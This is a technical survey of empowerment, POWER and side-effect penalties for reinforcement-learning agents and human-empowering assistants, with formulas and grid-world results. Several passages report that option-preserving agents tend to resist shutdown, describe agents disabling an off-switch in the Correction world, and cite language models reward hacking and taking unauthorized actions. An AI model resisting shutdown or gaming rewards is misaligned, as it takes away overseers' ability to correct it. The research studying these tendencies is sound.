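In a box-pushing puzzle, changing m in the same method changed how soon the player committed itself. A box blocked a doorway, and the player planned four moves. With m = 3, it usually cleared the doorway or pushed the box through. With m = 5, it most often stopped below the box without moving it, still able to push it to either side later. That position scored 5.25 bits (log₂ 38), compared with 4.95 bits (log₂ 31) for clearing the doorway at once. The designer still has to choose both n and m.

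*Goal-directed empowerment* puts a price on keeping control. Catenacci Volpi and Polani maximize empowerment over only those ways of acting whose expected reward stays above a chosen minimum:

$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S_{t+h} \mid S_t = s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[Q(s,A^h)] \ge \bar{Q}_s$$

The horizon is h steps, and Q is the expected reward from taking a given sequence of actions and then pursuing the task as well as possible. On one small grid, where each step before the goal reduced the reward by 1, keeping the full 1.93 bits of two-step control lowered the reward by an average of 1.78. As the agent put more weight on the goal, both its control and the lost reward fell towards zero.

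In another of their worlds, the shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow tunnel. An agent with little weight on the goal stopped at the entrance. With slightly more weight it stopped one cell in, and with about six times the original weight it went through. The objective combined a control horizon of only four steps, used to measure the agent's options, with a reward that covered the whole journey.

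Catenacci Volpi and Polani also tested whether the extra control was useful when the goal changed. In 10,000 simulations, they moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. The agent that had taken a longer, more open route did no worse than the one on the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. But they counted rewards only from the moment the goal moved, which leaves out anything the agent lost earlier by taking the detour. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detour was worth taking.

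Schneider and colleagues' remedy is to add up empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s)$$

Agents first learned to seek states with a high score and then were given places to reach. A fixed horizon worked worse when it was too short or too long. The discounted sum worked well, and the choice of λ made little difference, so it was set to 0.95 throughout. The advantage over starting from scratch was clear for simple learning algorithms but not for PPO, a more advanced one.

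This does not show that λ is unimportant when losses are permanent, because an agent in their grid world could reach most places from most others, so few losses could be permanent. For X and Y, with no limit on H, X scores higher whenever λ is below about 0.23. The threshold rises if the trap is further away. Suppose the agent has three possible positions at each step after choosing X and two after choosing Y, until X narrows to one end state and Y widens to four. At λ = 0.95, X scores higher if this early period lasts at least 29 steps.

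### POWER: how well an agent could do on average

Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome equal credit. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead look at what the best available course of action would be worth under each possible goal:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

R is a reward function drawn from a distribution over possible goals. V* is the *attainable utility*, the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s under that reward function. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives it for being in s, whatever it chooses. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ² and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ). Dividing by this sum turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

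If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of k rewards averages k/(k+1). An agent stuck in one state then has a POWER of 1/2. If it can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, its POWER falls from 2/3 at γ near 0 to 0.58 at γ near 1, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

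### How γ reverses the ranking

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula for worlds in which the agent's next choices don't depend on the path it took. The agent can then take the best of the available rewards at every step. For X and Y it gives

$$\text{POWER}(X) = \tfrac34(1-\gamma) + \tfrac12\gamma, \qquad \text{POWER}(Y) = \tfrac23(1-\gamma) + \tfrac45\gamma$$

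| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | POWER of X | POWER of Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | X |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.69 | X |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | Y |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.79 | Y |
| near 1 | very long | 0.50 | 0.80 | Y |

The two are equal at γ = 5/23, or about 0.217. The trap is so close that even a short-sighted agent usually avoids it. If the early period lasts 100 steps instead of one, the agent needs an effective horizon of more than about 66 steps to prefer Y.

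The thesis describes both extremes of the discount rate. At γ = 0, if each action has only one possible result, the move that gains the most POWER is to a state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot expect any move to increase its POWER, because later rewards count as much as immediate ones and it can already reach whatever the move would lead to. Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and far-sighted ones long-term POWER.

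Turner also proves that the ranking of states changes only finitely many times as γ rises, so it stays fixed once γ is above some value. But as in the two-path example, this value depends on how far in the future the loss is. It is 0.217 for the original X and Y, and about 0.985 when the early period lasts 100 steps.

A high γ has the same drawback as a large n. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Small inconveniences therefore barely affect the score, which mostly reflects losses that are permanent or would take a long time to undo.

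Delay also lowers the value of options. Suppose one state offers a choice between two permanent outcomes at the next step, and another offers a choice among four, but only after 100 steps with no choice. The second state has more POWER only if the effective horizon is longer than about 171 steps. If the horizon is shorter than about 92 steps, the second state has less POWER no matter how many outcomes it offers, because the best possible reward is 1. Empowerment has no such ceiling, because each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit.

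### When keeping options open tends to be optimal

Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define "most" by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative.

One of their results holds at every γ, but it requires the options that follow one action to contain a copy of those that follow another, with only the names of the states changed. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of states. They suggest that an agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it at once, since this would strictly reduce what the agent can do later.

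X and Y do not meet this condition, so their ranking can depend on γ. Y has too few immediate successors to contain a copy of X's options, and X has too few end states to contain a copy of Y's.

Another result applies to agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the states or cycles in which such an agent could remain matter, and Y leads to more of them than X does. If an agent must choose between X and Y and rewards are random as before, the best of the five end states is reached through Y four times out of five.

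The same reasoning implies that such agents tend to avoid shutdown if it is a single state they can never leave. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a related point about empowerment, which is zero in a terminal state because every action there has the same result. An agent whose objective is to preserve its own options over a long horizon therefore has a reason to resist being turned off.

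These theorems concern optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also weight every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers choose reward functions deliberately. A state can have high POWER even when going there is suboptimal for most goals, because POWER is an average and a few goals with a lot to gain can raise it.

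### The value of knowing the goal

POWER assumes that the agent knows its reward function before it makes its first choice. If it had to act without this knowledge, it would expect 0.5 per step on every path in the examples above. Any POWER above 0.5 therefore comes from being able to match actions to the goal. In general, the *value of reward information* in state s is

$$E_R\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_R(s,\gamma)\right] - \max_\pi E_R\left[V^\pi_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

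where π is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each state. The left-hand term lets the agent pick the best policy for each reward function, and the right-hand term makes it pick one policy for all of them. Turner makes the same kind of comparison, between the average best option and one fixed option, to prove that POWER is never below the average reward when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

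This has the same form as quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The unknown reward function corresponds to the unknown benefits of development, and policies correspond to the options of developing or preserving the land. Scaled the same way as POWER, the value of reward information at γ = 0.9 is 0.025 for X and 0.287 for Y.

This measure applies to an agent already in state s and leaves out what the agent gave up to get there. Like quasi-option value, it therefore doesn't show whether moving to s was a good choice.

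The timing of the information can matter more than γ. Suppose the agent learns its reward function one step later, after it has left X or Y. If it went through X, it has no more choices to make, so the information is worth nothing. If it went through Y, it can still choose among four end states, and the information is worth 0.3γ. Y now ranks above X at every γ above 0, so the ranking no longer reverses.

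If an assistant is waiting for a person to tell it its goal, options that expire before it finds out don't help it prepare. But people who already know what they want can use short-lived options now, so an objective meant to serve them too has to give near-term options a separate weight.

The result also depends on how different the possible outcomes are. If Y's four end states always had equal rewards, choosing among them would add no value, and X would have more POWER at every γ below 1. Counting the four outcomes in bits would not capture this either.

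Turner also considers an agent that learns its goal through correction. It acts for t steps before a supervisor switches it to the best policy for the true goal. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps, it loses at most a share 1 − γ^(t+k) of the difference between the best and worst totals it could have earned. When t and k add up to 100, this limit is 63% at γ = 0.99, about 10% at 0.999 and 1% at 0.9999. The proof assumes that the supervisor can install any policy, which Turner calls unrealistic.

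The bound fails if the agent must make an irreversible choice before the correction arrives. In one of Turner's examples, either choice can be the worst possible one for the true goal, and the worst-case loss is 100% at every γ above 0. One choice still destroys fewer options than the other, but a designer who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to prefer it.

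## Penalties for lost options in reinforcement learning, 2018 to 2020

Empowerment and POWER each score a single state. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and the University of California, Berkeley developed penalties for the options an agent destroys. These penalties compare the state the agent has produced with a *baseline*, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. They usually also need a discount factor, because an action can make a goal slower to reach without making it unreachable.

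Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two cases motivated this design. One robot can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, while another can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible steps would rule out the omelette, however much people wanted it. A penalty protects the vase and still allows the omelette if β is large enough to make the longer route worth taking but small enough that the omelette is still worth making.

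### Relative reachability

The *reachability* of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y by following policy π. The reachability discount γ_r is a separate setting from the discount on the task reward. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

The simplest penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. But this is already at its maximum once the agent has done anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every possible state:

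$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

A room with two vases has four possible states. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still makes half of all possible states unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty, but breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. An agent that has broken a few vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, which could correct this.

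Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it penalizes an agent for making one state unreachable even if another becomes reachable. The agent's empowerment may not change in that case.

### What the reachability discount does

Suppose one action moves a goal from 5 steps away to 8, and another makes a goal that was 50 steps away permanently unreachable. The table shows how much each action adds to the sum in the formula.

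| γ_r | Effective horizon (steps) | Delaying the near goal | Losing the far goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.160 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.605 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.951 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 1 |

When γ_r is 0.9, the penalty for a three-step delay is about 31 times the penalty for the permanent loss. The two penalties are equal when γ_r is about 0.955, which gives an effective horizon of 22 steps.

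With γ_r = 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching a state, so only irreversible losses are penalized. A change that takes a century to undo then carries no penalty, even though this setting may seem ideal for protecting long-run options. For an agent that acts once a day, a century is about 36,500 steps. If people could use an option without delay before the change, a century's delay lowers its reachability by 0.97 at γ_r = 0.9999 and by 0.31 at γ_r = 0.99999.

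A delay as long as the effective horizon incurs about 63% of the penalty for permanent loss. A designer could therefore set the horizon by asking how long people can go without an option before the delay is about as bad as losing it. But the discount factor γ_r, which sets this horizon, also determines how much weight distant options get, so raising it to protect them reduces the penalty for long delays.

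One way to separate the permanent loss from the three-step delay would be to divide each loss by the goal's reachability from the baseline. At γ_r = 0.9, the penalty would then be 1 for the permanent loss at any distance and 0.27 for the delay. But an option centuries away would count as much as one within reach, which some designers would not want.

### Three baselines and what they reward

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds. They scaled performance so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 was the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

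In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the dish in that case too, so the agent no longer gains by taking it. But this baseline caused a different problem in the Vase world, where the agent received 50 points for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent received a penalty for as long as the vase was intact. It therefore collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and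 colleagues call *offsetting*.

A reachability discount of γ_r = 0.99 could cause this on its own, because the agent received a small penalty when saving the vase delayed its access to states in which the vase was broken. With γ_r = 1, the delay carried no penalty and the agent left the vase alone.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent receives one penalty for each effect, so it gains nothing by reversing the effect later. Relative reachability with this baseline avoided both faults.

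Changing the baseline also changes the total penalty for a permanent loss. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized again at every remaining step, so at a task discount of 0.99 the total can be up to 100 times the single penalty under the stepwise baseline. A designer who switches baselines therefore has to set β again. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each penalty and world, using a performance score hidden from the agent. Their results show what a well-tuned penalty can do, but a designer without such a score may not find the right setting.

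In the Box world, from an earlier set of safety tests, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box aside. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route under every baseline. With the simpler penalty it never did, because even after pushing the box aside, the agent is on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting state.

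Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside. A penalty based on comparison with inaction would therefore not apply if the agent spilled the coffee while driving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline here, but note that such baselines are hard to define in general.

### Attainable utility preservation

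Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with goals in their 2019 method, *attainable utility preservation*. A designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. For auxiliary reward i, let Q_i(s,a) be the agent's attainable utility in state s if it takes action a first. The agent maximizes

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

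where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator turns the change into a share of what the agent could have attained by waiting.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty applies to gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues worried that an agent penalized only for losses could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases what it can attain. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

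The auxiliary rewards did not have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. They ran agents in five grid worlds, in episodes of at most 20 steps:

- In Options, the short route pushes a crate into a corner.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route.
- In Correction, the agent will be switched off unless it disables a switch within two steps.
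- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should let it arrive.

An agent with no penalty failed in the first three worlds. The full method produced the best outcome in all five, though it planned with a perfect model of each world. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed Correction and Offset. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so most of the difference seems to come from those two choices.

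### The sweep over γ

Turner and colleagues also varied γ in a version of the agent that learned by trial and error without a model. Low values penalized the agent heavily just for moving, because what it could attain depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. In Options, the best value was about 0.996, and results worsened as γ approached 1.

A follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), gives a bound that resembles the one on POWER and helps to explain the problem at low values of γ. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the maximum possible. For neighbouring cells (k = 1), this limit is 50% at γ = 0.5, 10% at 0.9 and 0.4% at 0.996, while a permanent loss can reach 100% at any γ.

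Turner and colleagues attribute the decline near 1 to a different cause, which is that learning takes more experience when the horizon is long. All their agents had the same 6,000 training episodes. The decline is therefore a reason to give a far-sighted agent more training or a better algorithm, not evidence that giving more weight to the distant future protects options less well.

The γ value of 0.996 is also not a recommendation for other settings. No episode lasted more than 20 steps, so the sweep could not show which γ would protect an option that people might need after 1,000 steps.

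They also varied the strength of the penalty and the number of auxiliary rewards. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and so all chance of pursuing the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for losing that chance was λ, which exceeded the goal's reward of 1. In Options, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner, evidently because doing so reduced what it could attain under many different goals.

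### Effects that arrive late

A stepwise comparison can miss harm that takes time to appear. In Correction, an agent that disables the switch stays on, while one that waits one step can still disable it at the next. Under an auxiliary reward for staying on, the two choices differ by only 1 point. If the agent instead compares disabling the switch with being off, the difference is 1/(1−γ), or 250 points at γ = 0.996.

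Turner and colleagues solved this with a planning agent that simulated taking the action and then doing nothing until step 9, and compared the result with doing nothing throughout. This agent left the switch alone, whereas the model-free version disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the two futures at a single later step still misses effects that appear after it.

Their own remedy compares the futures at every later step k and weights each comparison by (1−γ)γᵏ. A loss that begins k steps after the action then receives a fraction γᵏ of the full penalty. At γ = 0.99, this fraction is 90% after 10 steps and 13% after 200, so the penalty fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed step. Because γ is the task's discount factor, a short task horizon can leave a delayed permanent loss almost unpenalized even when γ_r is 1.

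Whatever the value of γ, the penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent some delayed losses. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so going on to the shop adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to take an extra step to close the door.

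Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the vase is broken in both futures. A penalty on all changes would make matters worse, since it would penalize the agent for saving the vase by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing the agent's world with one in which the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

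This brings back the risk of offsetting. They suggest addressing it with a task reward that the agent receives in every state where the rescued vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. The designer then has to specify which effects belong to the task, but doesn't have to list every possible side effect.

### A reward for future tasks

The same 2020 paper explained why side effects matter in the first place: someone may want the agent to do another task afterwards in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues added a reward for being able to do that unknown task:

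$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, E\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach it from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

The formula treats γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, each step has a 1% chance of being the last, and a task lasts 100 steps on average. If the next task is treated the same way, the chance that it lasts long enough for the agent to reach a goal 50 steps away is γ⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

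A designer who bases the horizon on usual task length can measure that length from records. But task length and the risk that operators will replace the system are both poor guides to how long people need their options. A warehouse robot whose jobs average ten minutes would get a ten-minute horizon, even if it could block a drain that the neighbourhood will need next winter.

Without a baseline, this reward also encourages interference. The problem gets worse as the horizon lengthens, which makes a reliable baseline more important. Suppose the world will move permanently from one state to another unless the agent stops it, as when a person eats the sushi. The agent prefers to stop the change unless the next task is at least 1/(1−γ) times as likely to need the later state as the earlier one. That threshold is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

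Krakovna and colleagues supplied the baseline by imagining a second agent that had done nothing during the current task. The real agent earns the future reward only once both have reached the goal:

$$E\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

If the second agent needs 5 steps to reach a goal and the real agent needs 8, the reward is γ⁸. If the real agent needs only 3, the reward is still γ⁵, so it gains nothing by making goals easier to reach than they would have been. In a world without chance events, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that it removes the incentive to interfere.

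Chance events complicate the proof. Suppose a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the others. To do both, it must compare its world with what this particular person would have done, rather than with an average over everything that might have happened. Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

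The experiments reused the Sushi and Box worlds, along with a world in which a vase stands on the shortest route. They also added puzzles in which an agent collects coins and may trap boxes to reach the coins faster. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and of side effects in the other worlds.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
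|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. Once the agent collected a coin, it permanently lost that reward and had no reason to avoid trapping the boxes. The exact future-task method with a baseline caused no harm in any world where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle but trapped about one box in three.

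The exact agents used γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the neural-network agents used γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps. The results therefore can't show how much of the extra harm came from the approximation and how much from the shorter horizon.

### Later tests

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

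A year later, Turner and colleagues got attainable utility preservation to work there with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network had produced from random exploration. They compared the same learning algorithm with and without the penalty on four tasks. On two tasks, the agent with the penalty caused 28% and 39% as many side effects as the algorithm without it and earned at least as much reward. On a third it caused 63% as many and earned less reward, and on the fourth it caused about three quarters as many. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not help, contrary to the 2019 results, and a strong enough penalty stopped the agent from moving at all.

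These agents used γ = 0.97, an effective horizon of about 33 steps, although their episodes on one task averaged about 780 steps. By the bound above, a change that took 100 steps to reverse could count for up to 95% as much as a permanent one. Turner and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and several other settings but not γ, so their results don't show whether a longer horizon would have worked better.

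Two years later, Turner and colleagues tested whether preserving attainable utility helps when a person reveals the true goal late. They let agents act for 10 steps in the Options and Damage environments, then gave them one of 1,000 random goals to pursue as well as possible. The agent with the penalty did better than the one without it on 78% of the goals in Options but only 49% in Damage, and the team could not explain the difference. Random goals may not depend much on whether the agent has bumped into someone. If so, an agent can protect its own ability to pursue random goals and still harm people.

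*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that relative reachability has a related limit because it measures only what the acting agent can reach. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key loses none of its own options, even if everyone else loses some of theirs.

The theory in the 2022 work also provides a way to set the strength of the penalty. If a person has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the agent should multiply the attainable utility it has lost by p/(1−p). This multiplier is about 0.01 when the agent expects to wait 100 steps and 0.11 when it expects to wait 10. A designer who can estimate the wait therefore doesn't have to find the multiplier by trial and error. But Turner and colleagues described the choice of baseline as "more of an art than a science", and the review *Low impact agency* (2023) found many open problems even in defining low impact.

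Designers still reuse parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

Researchers have also given the old grid worlds to language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box into the corner in the box world earns 45 points of visible reward but a true score of 35, while the safe detour earns 43 on both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 points of visible reward and a true score of 34.8, which suggests that it often left the box stuck. The prompt didn't mention the goal or any safety concern. No model in the study had a penalty for lost options, so the result is evidence that the problem persists, but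 it doesn't test the remedy.

Side effects also occur in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorized action, such as contacting the wrong person. The test didn't check whether these actions were permanent, so it doesn't show how many of them destroyed an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests a less obvious risk, that reading something can permanently prevent a change the agent needs to make later.

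The penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, including smaller language models. The formula needs no discount factor, and how far ahead the penalty protects options depends on how far ahead the overseers look when they assign scores. The method also strengthens the penalty after each observed failure and weakens it after safe actions, to hold the average failure rate at a chosen target. This works for recoverable mistakes, but the adjustment comes too late to prevent a permanent loss.

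## Assistants that enlarge human choice, 2020 to 2025

An agent that protects only its own options can still leave people with fewer. Between 2020 and 2025, several teams built assistants that try to increase a person's options instead. Such an assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants, so it can't obstruct them by guessing wrong. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner) gives the example of caregiving, where the aim may be to increase someone's general autonomy rather than to help with one task.

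But people want to use up some of their options and keep others. An assistant that only counts options can get in their way, and a longer horizon sometimes makes this worse.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), added a person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

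The ordinary reward covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets the weight of the empowerment term. The designer chooses T, the number of steps over which empowerment is measured. T sets how far ahead the assistant looks when it scores a situation. The assistant maximizes a sum of R discounted by γ, which sets how much weight later situations get.

In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. With the empowerment term, the person always reached their goal, in 4.8 steps on average. Another assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements. It needed only 2.57 steps when it had two candidate goals and one was right. The person succeeded only 55% of the time when the right goal was missing from the assistant's list, and 50% of the time when every cell was a candidate. In the failed trials,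 the assistant had pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further evidence about the goal and neither made any progress.

Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game most players find very hard, with a copilot that shared the controls but could not see the landing site. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so the copilot's bonus measured how widely the craft's final positions spread over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that had no bonus. The bonus mostly led the copilot to steady and slow the craft. This is good evidence that a crude measure of near-term control can help real people, but a short game can't test whether the measure protects long-run options.

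### A short horizon can block the way

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewarded a helper for the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within n steps. In one grid, where the leader's goal lay in a dead end, the helper blocked the entrance when the horizon n was short but stayed out of the way when it was long enough.

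For example, suppose a three-cell corridor leads off a room of 25 cells and ends in a wall, and a person can stay put or move one cell at each step. In one step they can reach five cells from the middle of the room but only two from the end of the corridor, so a helper with n = 1 does best to keep them out of the corridor. A helper with n = 12 lets them in, because even from the end of the corridor they can reach all 27 cells that the helper isn't occupying, while blocking the corridor would leave them only 25.

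As in the earlier example of 64 rooms, a long look-ahead hides differences in how much choice there is in the near term, but here that keeps the helper from giving weight to a temporary loss of choice.

This works only because the person can walk back out. If a gate locks behind anyone who enters the corridor, the person can reach at most three cells from then on, so a far-sighted helper has a strong reason to keep them out. This measure is highest when the person could go through the gate at any moment but never does.

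### One discount factor with two jobs

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used a different objective:

$$\mathcal{E} = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here aᴴ is the person's action, and s⁺ is the state after a random number of further steps, about 1/(1−γ) on average. The same γ sets both how far ahead the assistant looks for the effects of each choice and how much weight it gives to later choices. Heitzig and Potham's objective for human power has a separate factor for each. With only one factor, a designer can't protect people's ability, far into the future, to make choices with quick effects without also judging every choice by its distant effects.

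Myers and colleagues proved that if γ is close enough to 1, a person's average reward over many possible goals is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of their empowerment. This is only a lower bound, so more empowerment need not mean more reward. It also applies to an average over goals, and someone with unusual goals could do worse than that average.

The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. If they must be able to do so from any state, as the name "ergodicity" suggests, then no loss is permanent. The guarantee for long horizons would then not cover permanent losses, which are the main reason to want a long horizon.

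Another difficulty is that the formula is computed from the person's usual behaviour, whereas classical empowerment takes the maximum over everything they could do. Someone who always takes the same action therefore scores 0 bits for any value of γ, however many options they have.

The experiments used simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, teams with this assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, against 69 with an assistant that acted at random and 5 with the AvE method. In a ring-shaped kitchen the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. The new method scales better. However, Myers and colleagues compared whole methods rather than time horizons, so the results don't show which γ a designer should choose.

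### Language models that stop at the next decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them involves little choice. The assistant should write them and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

To train the assistant, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut was. They kept the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that stretch.

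Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, and 78% said they preferred the trained one. Overall, the programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the trained one. It also interrupted them less, with about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333.

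The underlying objective is the 2024 objective with γ = 0, so it covers only the programmer's next action. The method stops where the text becomes hard to predict, whether or not the decision matters. For example, it can stop at a variable name that is hard to guess but makes no difference, and continue past a command that deletes the old copy of a database after the data has been moved, which may be both predictable and permanent.

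In a code editor this does little harm, because the programmer can reject or delete a bad suggestion. Ellis and colleagues also propose assistants that take predictable actions automatically, and their simulated tests used a probability threshold of about 80%. An assistant that acted on the same threshold could be wrong up to one time in five, which may be acceptable for a reversible action but not for a permanent one. It would need a separate check for irreversibility, since a score with γ = 0 can't provide one.

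### Holding options and spending them

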